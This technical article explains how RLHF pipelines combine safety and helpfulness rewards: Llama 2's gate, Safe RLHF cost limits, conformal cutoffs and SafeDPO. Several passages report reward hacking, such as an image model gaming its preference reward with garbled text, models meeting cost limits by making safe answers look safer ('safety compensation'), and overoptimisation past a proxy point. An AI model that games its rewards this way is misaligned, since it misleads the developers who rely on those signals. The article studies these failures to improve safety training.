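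Whitening can't fix this because it happens after the gate has merged the scores. If the merged scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the two rewards become −0.41 and −0.97. The less safe response would still have the higher reward with any other mean and standard deviation, since whitening subtracts the same number from both rewards and divides both by the same positive number. For the same reason, if safety scores vary three times as much as helpfulness scores before whitening, they still do afterwards. Whitening the merged scores is different from standardising each model's scores separately before combining them.

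The KL penalty would not have limited this much either. Meta set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.01, the gap of 0.56 between the whitened rewards would make a perfectly optimized model multiply the first response's probability, relative to the other's, by e^56. Meta used tests on held-out prompts to stop training early, and the short run probably limited the damage more than the penalty did.

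Meta could remove the fault by raising every helpfulness score below 0.15 to 0.15 before the gate. No response that passed could then earn less than one that failed, but the reward would no longer distinguish between the least helpful responses. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the responses that fail is less reliable. A penalty of 2 would put the first response at −3.82, below the second, but a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.01 would earn −4.60, still less than the first.

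Meta reported that adding adversarial prompts to reinforcement learning raised safety scores on the safety test set, made very low safety scores rarer, and left helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set about the same. But this comparison used the same two reward models, and most of its safety prompts were of the kind Meta would tag, so it provides little evidence of how often the fault at the threshold affected training.

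### Extreme scores and the call for calibration

The scale of the scores mattered more when Meta experimented with adding margins to the loss. On the helpfulness model, the large margin raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", while accuracy on the closest pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting them into a high group and a low one. As a result, the gate handles more responses with helpfulness scores near 0, where the fault at the threshold occurs.

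Reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, so *Llama 2* recommends future work on reward calibration.

The Llama 2 paper also presents evidence that the reward scores were already meaningful for single responses. Three annotators rated each response in a test set on a 7-point scale, and the average reward score rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety. Meta concluded that its reward models were "well calibrated" with human preferences, even though they had been trained on pairs of responses.

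This is a better test of the zero than ranking accuracy because it compares responses to different prompts. But it is still a weak test of a threshold, because the average score would still rise with the rating if all the scores were shifted or stretched. Offsets that varied at random between prompts would mostly average out too, and would only widen the spread of scores at each rating. To check a threshold of 0.15, Meta would need to know how often people judge responses that score close to 0.15 to be unsafe, on the prompts where the threshold applies. And since annotators rated helpfulness and safety separately, the ratings can't show how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of safety.

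Meta also used the safety model to compare answers to the same prompt, which doesn't require a meaningful zero because any offset in the scores cancels. Meta had the language model answer adversarial prompts with an added instruction to be safe, planning to fine-tune it on these answers with the instruction removed. The new answers were sometimes worse, so Meta kept one only if the safety model scored it higher than the original answer.

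### What later Llama models did

For Llama 3, Meta relied mainly on comparisons of this kind. It trained one reward model covering different capabilities and dropped the margin, which had helped less as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used the reward model mainly to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to the same prompt for fine-tuning. It replaced reinforcement learning on a reward score with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO needed less computing power and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

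Meta still used one absolute threshold when filtering training data. It counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter. This compares scores across prompts, so a prompt's offset could determine whether its examples passed. Meta also used a second filter, in which Llama 3 rated each example. The two filters often gave different results, and Meta kept examples that passed either one.

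Meta also released a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, which developers can use to block unsafe prompts and responses after training. Meta trained it on labels for single prompts and responses, so it doesn't have the offset problem, but developers still have to trade misses against false alarms. In English, filtering both prompts and responses cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Filtering only responses cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. Developers can also turn the classifier on for only some categories of harm.

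Llama 4's training used reinforcement learning again. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material, lists light fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO.

### Later gates

Other developers have kept the safety gate but changed the signal that controls it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if a safety classifier labels both a response's reasoning and its final answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise, including when either is labeled "Controversial". A model trained on this reward alone could learn to refuse everything, so the report also tests a hybrid that adds a helpfulness score from a separate reward model.

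*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) chooses the reward by prompt type. Harmless and ambiguous prompts get a score from a general preference model. Harmful prompts get a safety reward based on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates a response from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. This reward also jumps at its threshold, from 0.9 to 1, but the jump always favours the safer response. Because the same model scores all responses to a prompt, a safety score is never compared with a helpfulness score for the same prompt. This split gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using the preference model for every prompt.

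OpenAI removed the threshold in the training method it used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Multiplying requires a meaningful zero, and here a safety score of 0 means a severe or definite violation of a written policy. If two responses have the same nonzero helpfulness score, the safer one earns more. Responses also earn helpfulness credit for explaining a refusal or suggesting alternatives, so a careful refusal can score well.

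When the safety score is between 0 and 1, multiplying the two scores still lets higher helpfulness make up for lower safety. A response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.3 scores 0.27, while a blunt refusal with helpfulness 0.1 and safety 1 scores 0.1. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two models also differed in their earlier fine-tuning, so these gains can't all be attributed to multiplying the scores.

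### Vetoes in a text-to-image system

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combine three rewards for image generation. The first comes from a Bradley-Terry model of which images people prefer. The other two come from checklists of yes-or-no questions, which another AI model answers by looking at the image. One rewards including what the prompt asked for, and the other rewards leaving out anything it didn't ask for. They standardise each reward separately over each batch and add the three with equal weights.

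Unrequested details are a fault in some images and welcome in others, so a language model labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the second checklist's reward counts only for strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. With Google's Gemini as the judge, the trained image model beat the original model in 64.2% of comparisons when the reward was limited to strict prompts, and in 60.5% when it wasn't.

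During training, the image model also learned to exploit the preference reward, for example by adding garbled text or making cartoons look like photographs. Ban and colleagues wrote detectors for these faults. If a detector that applies to the prompt finds a fault, a positive preference reward is set to 0 and a negative one is unchanged. An image without faults gets no bonus. Unlike failing Llama 2's threshold, triggering this veto can never raise an image's reward.

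But the veto does depend on where zero is, which here is the average preference score over a batch of 48 prompts with 24 images each. If the preference model's offset is high for one prompt, all its images might have standardised scores between 1 and 3. If the image at 3 has a fault, the veto drops it to 0, below all the others. If the offset for another prompt is low and its images score between −3 and −1, a faulty image at −1 keeps its score and still ranks first. Without the veto, these offsets would cancel, because the training algorithm later subtracts each prompt's average reward. Using each prompt's own average preference score as the zero would remove the offset before the veto, but the veto's effect on an image would then depend on the other images for its prompt.

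The veto worked much better than adding a reward for avoiding the faults. With the researchers' own preference model, the win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% with the added reward. With PickScore, a public preference model, the rates were 57.1% and 41.9%. Leaving the detectors out did slightly better than the veto in both cases, at 64.2% and 58.1%. The two kinds of training produced models that failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. These results all come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

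## What does a cost limit mean in Safe RLHF?

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit, rather than swapping one model's score for the other's as Llama 2's gate does. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. The safety labels give 0 a fairly clear meaning, but −3 is much harder to interpret.

### Three rounds of training

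Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, which often complied with harmful requests, into Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 over three rounds. In each round, they ran the current language model on a set of prompts, had annotators judge the responses, and trained a new reward model and a new cost model on the judgments. They then updated the language model with reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

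Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. Annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The procedure comes from a companion dataset, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which required every safe response to rank above every unsafe one on harmlessness, so the harmlessness rankings could not contradict the labels.

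The reward model has the ordinary pairwise loss. The cost model's loss adds a term for each response's label:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ × C₁) − log σ(s₂ × C₂).

Here C₁ is the cost of the response that annotators ranked as more harmful, and C₂ is the cost of the other. The sign s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The pairwise term is the Bradley-Terry loss with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The label terms are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

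### How far the labels fix the zero

Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining, for each prompt, a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Labeling a response "unsafe" is then like judging it more harmful than the boundary response. The Bradley-Terry model gives this judgment a probability of σ(C), which the label term uses. Because the boundary response has a cost of 0 for every prompt, it gives costs a shared reference point across prompts, which ordinary comparisons don't provide.

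Suppose a safe response has a cost of −2 and an unsafe response to the same prompt has a cost of +2. The pairwise term of the loss is 0.02, and the two label terms add up to 0.25. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the pairwise term at 0.02 but raises the sum of the label terms to 1.32, because the safe response now has a positive cost. Meta's auxiliary loss for Llama 2 served the same purpose as the label terms.

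When every response to a prompt is safe, the labels push the costs below zero but don't determine how far below. Subtracting another 3 from all of them would reduce the loss slightly. Two cost models released by PKU-Alignment, a Peking University team, give different costs to the same safe reply, "Hello! How can I help you today?" The round-one model gives it −10.75 in an example from PKU-Alignment, and the unified model, trained on data from all three rounds, gives it −7.66. If read as log-odds, these costs would mean that the greeting has a 1 in 47,000 or a 1 in 2,100 chance of being unsafe. The smaller BeaverTails release has 30,207 labelled responses of all kinds, far too few to check either figure.

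So the labels fix the sign of the cost for most prompts, but they don't determine much of the offset for harmless prompts. The sign is enough to sort responses into safe and unsafe, but not to calculate an average, which depends on the size of every cost.

### How the multiplier moves

Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. During training they alternate between updating the language model and updating the Lagrange multiplier, λ, using the rule

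ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed and the average is a moving average of recent cost scores. Round two used an α of 0.04 and a starting λ of 0.5. If the average cost was 2 above the limit at that point, λ would rise by about 4%, and if it was 2 below, λ would fall by about 4%. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. It also makes a large multiplier move faster: at a λ of 5, the same excess would raise it by 49%.

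The language model's update divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so apart from an extra term that preserves earlier fine-tuning, training maximises the average of

(helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

minus β times the KL penalty. At a λ of 1 the two scores have equal weight, and at a λ of 4 the cost has 80% of the weight.

This division makes the method more sensitive to the cost model's unit than the ideal constrained solution is. If all the costs were four times as large, a λ of 0.25 would balance reward and cost as a λ of 1 did before. But training would divide the total by 1.25 instead of 2, so both scores would have 1.6 times as much weight relative to the KL penalty, and the language model could move further from its starting point. This would happen even with a cost limit of 0.

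### Reading −3 as a probability

Several other settings changed between rounds along with the limit. The shares of prompts and responses below come from counts that Dai and colleagues published.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Regularisation of the cost model | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 27% | 30% | 27% |
| Unsafe responses, as a share of those in the comparisons | 51% | 30% | 11% |
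| Safety labels the cost model got right | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

If the cost model had learned only from the labels, its score would estimate the log-odds that an annotator calls the response unsafe. A cost of −3 would then mean a 4.7% chance of being called unsafe. Dai and colleagues describe the limit as controlling the probability of harmful responses, but they list −3 among the training settings without deriving it from a target probability.

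The pairwise term can move costs away from these log-odds. Suppose annotators would call one response to a prompt unsafe 1% of the time and another 5% of the time. The log-odds are −4.6 and −2.9, and a cost gap of that size predicts that 84% of annotators would rank the second response as more harmful. If only 60% did, the pairwise term would pull the costs closer together, and if 99% did, it would push them farther apart. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness rankings, so there is no reason to expect the labels and rankings to imply the same gap in cost, and the trained cost is a compromise between them.

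Regularisation has a larger effect. In rounds two and three, the loss included 0.01 times the average squared cost, which pulls every score towards 0. If annotators always label a response safe, the label term alone would keep pushing its cost down indefinitely. With regularisation, the cost settles at about −3.4, if we ignore the pairwise term and assume that the network can score each response independently. Read as log-odds, −3.4 would mean a 3% chance of an unsafe label, although the response never receives one.

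On that calculation, a limit of −3 is close to the lowest average cost a regularised cost model would give, while in round one it would have been moderate. Real networks don't match the calculation exactly, because they generalise between responses and stop training early. But the calculation shows that a developer could change how strict a limit of −3 is by changing a training setting that has nothing to do with safety.

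A limit of −3 may not have meant the same thing even in rounds two and three, which used the same regularisation. Each round's cost model learned from different responses, and far fewer of the responses were unsafe in round three.

### What an average hides

Even if the cost model's scores were log-odds, an average of −3 wouldn't mean that 4.7% of responses were unsafe. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and the other 10% have a clearly unsafe cost of +6, the average cost is −3, but converting each cost to a probability of being unsafe before averaging gives 11.6%.

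A language model can also meet the limit by making safe responses look safer. If the cost of the safe responses in this example fell from −4 to −5, perhaps because the model added warnings to them, the limit would allow 18% of responses to have a cost of +6. Yet that drop only reduces a safe response's chance of being unsafe from 1.8% to 0.7%. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

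Harmless prompts make this problem worse because the labels barely constrain the costs of their responses. In round two, about 30% of the prompts were unrelated to safety, and Dai and colleagues used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. If the responses to these prompts all had the greeting's cost of −10.75, the remaining responses could average +0.3, which is on the unsafe side, and the overall average would still be −3. If the harmless responses scored −7.66 instead, the rest would have to average −1.0. The limit on risky prompts would therefore depend on how the cost model scores greetings and recipes, and on how many such prompts the developer includes.

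A developer could avoid this last problem by averaging only over risky prompts, but an average limit would still allow rare, severe harm. Later methods instead limit the probability of harm or its whole distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting even its average limit. The average is still used as a starting point, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

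### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues tested the labels most directly by training a harm model on the round-one comparisons alone. It correctly predicted 69.5% of the rankings but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The full cost model correctly predicted 74.47% of the rankings and 95.62% of the labels.

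Moving the threshold would have fixed the comparison-only model if its only problem had been a misplaced zero. The overlap that Dai and colleagues saw could instead come from offsets that differ between prompts, or from a failure to learn what makes a response unsafe. The second explanation is plausible because only about 15% of the round-one pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response. Ranking accuracy on those mixed pairs would help distinguish the two explanations, since offsets cancel within a pair, but the paper gives only the overall accuracy.

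The cost model's accuracy on safety labels then dropped by about ten points after round one, perhaps because the responses became harder to judge. Beaver-v1, for instance, sometimes refused a question about murder weapons and then described several. If round three's test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe responses as its comparisons, a rule that called every response safe would have been right 89% of the time, more often than the cost model. For a limit on harm, the number of unsafe responses that get a negative cost matters more than overall accuracy, which doesn't measure it.

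The language models did become much safer. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators also found Beaver-v3 more helpful, so it didn't become safe just by refusing everything. The 2.45% isn't directly comparable with the 4.7% that −3 would imply, because the evaluation used different prompts from training. Dai and colleagues also used human ratings to help choose which training checkpoint to keep, so the limit alone did not determine the final rate of harm.

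The unified cost model split Alpaca-7B's responses almost evenly around 0, and annotators called 53.08% of them harmful, which is some evidence that zero was in roughly the right place. But scores could still be too high on some prompts and too low on others, because these errors could cancel out in the overall split.

Dai and colleagues also compared the adaptive multiplier with fixed weights on the cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's responses against Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 and above favoured safety too much. Even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

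This is a little surprising, because the ideal solution to the constrained problem is a weighted sum with a fixed weight. The best fixed weight might lie between 2 and 5, a range Dai and colleagues didn't test, or the benefit might come from changing the weight during training. The KL penalty may also have differed. The published formula for the fixed-weight reward doesn't divide by 1 plus the weight, so at a weight of 100 the penalty would have had almost no influence.

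An offset in the cost model can distort the adaptive multiplier but not a fixed weight, so the adaptive method's success suggests that the cost model's zero was good enough in this setting. That success is weak evidence that −3 was the right limit or that offsets were small, because the paper reports no runs with other limits or deliberately shifted costs. A moderate error in the average offset might also do little visible harm, since it would only make training somewhat stricter or looser. The results all come from 7-billion-parameter language models with cost models of the same size, so they don't show how offsets behave in larger models.

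### Using a classifier instead

If the labels provide the zero, a developer might drop the rankings and use a safety classifier as the cost. Dai and colleagues tried this with a classifier's raw scores and found that it improved safety much less. Ji and colleagues had similar results for BeaverTails, where they trained 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used their average or highest probability as the cost. GPT-4 again compared the trained models with Alpaca-7B:

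| Cost signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

The rankings probably help because they distinguish between two unsafe responses, so training can reward the language model for becoming less harmful before it becomes safe. The average is also flawed because a response that is certainly harmful in one category and harmless in the other 13 gets a cost of only 0.07.

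The BeaverTails comparison may partly reflect a cost limit that was too low for the classifier-based runs. Those runs used a probability as the cost, which is never negative, and the training formula in the paper has an implicit limit of 0. If they used that limit, they could never have satisfied the constraint, and λ would have kept rising however safe the language model became. The test by Dai and colleagues is fairer on this point because it used raw classifier scores, which can be negative.

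### What the later dataset changed

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) expanded the data to 265,000 labelled responses, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. GPT-4 now analysed each response first and recommended a label, which annotators could see while making their own judgment. Ji and colleagues report that this made the labels more consistent. More consistent labels tend to widen the gaps between scores, so a limit of −3 could mean something different on a cost model trained with the new data.

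Ji and colleagues don't report the limit they used. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared constrained training on separate rankings with ordinary RLHF on a single overall ranking. For the model based on Llama 2, constrained training beat the starting model on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, compared with 88.6% for ordinary RLHF. For the model based on the original LLaMA, the figures were 86.5% and 86.1%. Because the data and the training method both changed, the gains could come from either.

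The new project also included a better test of 0 as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Annotators graded the safety of individual responses, including some from language models that hadn't contributed to the training data. Grades of 3 or lower counted as unsafe. Average cost fell as the grades improved and crossed 0 between grades 3 and 4, where the boundary should be. This supports using 0 as a threshold, but only on average, and it provides no similar support for −3.

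The severity levels could help give the cost model's unit a meaning, but the published loss doesn't use them. Its labels are +1 or −1, so advice on leaving a restaurant without paying gets the same label as advice on releasing a deadly virus. Rankings compare responses to the same prompt, so they would rarely separate these two. If annotators are equally sure that both responses are unsafe, the loss doesn't require the virus advice to have a higher cost.

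## How can a safety limit be set without trusting the model's zero?

Safe RLHF sets a limit of −3, measured from the cost model's zero and in the cost model's units. Later methods depend less on the cost model. They require an improvement over the starting model, find the limit by experiment, constrain more than the average cost, or replace the cost score with labels.

### Requiring an improvement over the starting model

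Huang and colleagues limit the change in average cost instead of its level. Written with costs, their constraint is

(starting model's average cost) − (trained model's average cost) ≥ b,

where b is the smallest acceptable improvement. An offset raises both averages equally, even if it differs between prompts, so it cancels. This works only if the developer uses the same prompts for both averages.

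An absolute limit L on average cost is equivalent to a required improvement b, where b is the starting model's average cost minus L. With one fixed cost model, both give the same result. The choice matters when the developer retrains the cost model, because a new zero changes how strict L is without affecting b.

The required improvement is still in the cost model's units, and its effect depends on how safe the starting model is. In the three-response example, the harmful answer has a cost of 3, the safe answer −1 and the refusal −2. Suppose the required improvement, b, is 1 and there is no KL penalty. A starting model that always gives the harmful answer could give it 75% of the time after training. A starting model that always gives the safe answer would have to refuse every time after training. If the developer multiplied the costs by 4 and left b at 1, the first model could give the harmful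 answer 94% of the time instead of 75%.

Huang and colleagues choose the Lagrange multiplier before training. They sample 128 responses from the starting model for each of 1,000 prompts and score them. They then reweight the responses, using the formula for the ideal trained model, to predict how much safety would improve at each value of the multiplier. Finally, they train the language model once, with the multiplier fixed at a value predicted to give the required improvement.

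The predictions were tested on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's round-one reward and cost models. At a multiplier of 0.75, for instance, the predicted improvement was 2.82, and the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's improvement was 2.49 to 3.07. The prediction fell within the interval for six of the eight multipliers, and for the other two the model improved more than predicted. The same cost model was used to predict and measure the improvement, so the test shows that the method reaches its target, but not how much reaching it reduces harm. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, the method was the safest of those tested at any given level of helpfulness.

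A relative limit also lets a developer do without a cost model. A language model trained on safety comparisons with DPO gives an implicit safety score, equal to β times the log of the ratio of its probability for a response to the starting model's. This score is missing an offset for each prompt, which is impractical to compute but is needed only for an absolute limit. Huang and colleagues found that this version did slightly worse than the one with separate reward and cost models, mainly because the implicit scores were less accurate.

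### Finding the limit by measurement

A developer can also look for the reward score beyond which more training makes responses worse, as the language model exploits the reward model's errors. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the proxy point. Up to that point, higher scores go with better responses.

Their most successful method keeps the language model as close as possible to the starting model while each reward model's average score hits its proxy point:

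minimise KL(trained model, starting model), subject to average score i = θᵢ for every reward model i.

Here θᵢ is the proxy point for reward model i. Adding 5 to every score would raise the measured peak by 5, and doubling every score would double the peak. Measuring the threshold therefore removes the effect of both the offset and the scale, as long as the developer measures again whenever the reward model changes.

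Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply in wording, and the other how well it matched the reference reply's intent. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity replaced human judgment. They trained models on each reward alone and recorded where the evaluation score peaked, then fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of reward scores. This pair differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards were correlated, and it worked better as a target.

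Two of the constrained methods beat ordinary training with fixed weights when both approaches had ten preliminary runs for tuning. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse. A change of 10% is meaningful because both rewards have a natural zero, which a Bradley-Terry score lacks. So the experiment supports measuring thresholds, but it did not test the method on scores with unknown offsets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model based on a language model, using a second reward model in place of people. It repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative threshold.

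The main drawback of this method is that it needs ground-truth evaluations. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of training runs by adjusting the thresholds during a single run, but they still had to query the evaluation measure. A proxy point also marks where quality peaks, which may not be where harm becomes acceptable. To set a safety limit this way, a developer would have to train models to several different average costs, have people label their responses, and pick a cost at which few enough were harmful.

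### Choosing a cutoff for a target error rate

For a gate, which judges responses one at a time, a developer can use conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set cutoffs on held-out data. The aim is a cutoff t such that

P(a new unsafe response has a cost below t) ≤ α,

where α is the share of unsafe responses that the developer is willing to miss. The developer collects n responses that people have labelled unsafe and sorts them by cost. The cutoff is the k-th lowest cost, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down, and the gate accepts only responses that cost less.

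With 999 unsafe responses and an α of 5%, the cutoff is the 50th lowest cost. If a new unsafe response comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing among the lowest 50 and passing the gate. With fewer than 19 labelled unsafe responses, the only way to guarantee the 5% limit is to reject everything.

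Llama 2's threshold of 0.15 missed 45% of the unsafe responses on Meta's test set. Meta could have used this procedure to choose a miss rate in advance, though a lower miss rate would have meant more false alarms.

Adding a constant to all the costs, or multiplying them by a positive constant, moves the cutoff along with the scores, so the gate accepts the same responses. But if the offset differs between prompts, the gate might miss almost no unsafe answers about tax and a large share of those about chemistry, even though the overall miss rate would still be 5%.

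The guarantee also stops holding if the developer uses the gate as a training reward. Training makes the language model favour responses that pass, including unsafe ones that the cost model scores too low, so its responses no longer resemble the labelled ones. The developer would need new labels for the trained model's responses to set a new cutoff.

### High confidence and whole distributions

An average measured on a sample may satisfy a limit by luck. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with this by requiring

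P(average cost ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of error. It trains a candidate model and then tests it on data it has held back, and only a model that passes goes into use. In evaluations by reward and cost models and by GPT, HC-RLHF's models were both more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF's.

The confidence requirement does not remove the cost model's offset or scale. If the cost model scores everything 3 points too low, a model that is too harmful can pass, and a larger test set would only increase confidence in the wrong result.

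A model can meet a limit on average cost even if many of its responses score as unsafe. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a cost limit of 0 and scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The average cost was −0.58, with a standard deviation of 16.70. If all 10,000 scores were independent, the 95% upper bound on the average would be about −0.31, so the model would pass a high-confidence test that its average cost is below 0. But if the costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of the responses would still be on the unsafe side of 0. Liu and colleagues note that their objective puts less emphasis on the variance than on the average.

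RAD, a 2026 method, constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes its constraint as one of dominance. In the standard form of such a constraint,

P(trained model's cost > t) ≤ P(benchmark's cost > t), for every t.

The trained model's responses must exceed each cost level no more often than the benchmark's do, so it can't make up for a few terrible responses by making safe ones look safer.

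If the benchmark is the starting model, multiplying all the costs by a positive constant or adding the same constant to them doesn't affect the result, because both distributions change in the same way. Offsets that differ between prompts can still change it. Suppose the starting model's responses cost 1 on prompt A and 3 on prompt B, and the trained model's cost 3 on A and 1 on B. The two distributions are identical, so the trained model passes. Adding 10 to every cost on prompt A makes the starting model's costs 11 and 3 and the trained model's costs 13 and 1, so the trained model fails. A limit on how far the average cost can rise above the starting model's is unaffected by any of these offsets, but it depends on the scale of the costs.

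A guarantee about a cost score applies to harm only if the score tracks harm on the responses the trained model produces. Training weakens that link because it favours responses with low cost scores, and testing on held-out prompts doesn't help if the same cost model scores the responses. Human labels test harm more directly. If people find nothing unsafe in 299 randomly chosen responses, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe responses is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses, again with none unsafe. Either result covers only prompts like those in the test and harms that the labellers can recognise.

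### Replacing the cost model with a classifier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Its score lies between 0 and 1, and the labels fix both ends of the scale. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a limit on their average is a limit on the share of unsafe responses.

Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can push safe responses above the zero threshold. A set of k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels, and the most harmful of several safe responses could get a positive cost. They construct an example of this with five responses.

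But Safe RLHF's published loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. If the highest-cost safe response has a cost of 0, a comparison with another safe response pushes that cost up with a gradient of at most ½, while its label in the same comparison pushes it down with a gradient of exactly ½. If the network could score each response independently, the comparisons could not push a safe response's cost above 0. The errors that Pandit and colleagues found are therefore more likely to come from how real networks generalise.

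Those errors were large. They had a model trained with Safe RLHF answer 1,000 prompts, and people checked the responses that each cost model called safe:

| Cost model | Called safe | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| New classifier | 786 | 714 |

The Safe RLHF cost model therefore rejected at least 628 responses that people considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to alarming words. In one case, it marked a refusal as unsafe because the refusal described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. But when each model called a response safe, it was right about 91% of the time. A threshold of zero that was too strict for these prompts would produce the same pattern, and counts at a single threshold aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

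The method also fixes the penalty weight, λ, instead of adjusting it during training. It maximises

average helpfulness − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0),

so there is no penalty while the average is within the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R / ε, where R is the largest possible reward. With an R of 10 and an ε of 0.01, λ would have to be 1,000. In practice they use a moderate weight chosen by experiment, without calculating R, so the proof doesn't certify the models they trained. It also covers only the average cost, not each response.

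Human judges compared the new model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues had found that a classifier worked less well than their cost model, but the training data for the classifier used here included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The penalty was also different, so we can't tell from these results how much either change helped.

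### Giving every unsafe response the same penalty

SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues developed, and BSO, from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use no cost score at all. They start from the reward

helpfulness − C × s,

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and C is the penalty. As C grows without bound, the ideal trained model's probability of giving an unsafe response falls to zero. No amount of helpfulness can then make up for being unsafe, so the developer doesn't need an exchange rate.

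With a finite penalty, high enough helpfulness scores can still outweigh harm. In the three-response example, suppose the responses start out equally likely, β is 1, and only the harmful answer is labelled unsafe. With no penalty, the ideal trained model gives the harmful answer 88% of the time. A penalty of C = 5 lowers this to 5%, but doubling the helpfulness scores raises it to 27%. An unlimited penalty eliminates the harmful answer at either scale.

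Very large penalties make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues get most of the same effect by changing the data. They swap the two responses in a comparison if annotators found the unsafe one more helpful than the safe one, so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. They drop the pair if both responses are unsafe. They then train directly on the remaining comparisons, as in DPO, with a moderate C to encourage an extra gap between safe and unsafe responses.

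Nguyen and colleagues show that SafeDPO is BSO with one particular loss. That loss caps the weight of any one pair, while their preferred version gives much more weight to pairs where the model still favours the unsafe response. They report a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness with models of 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

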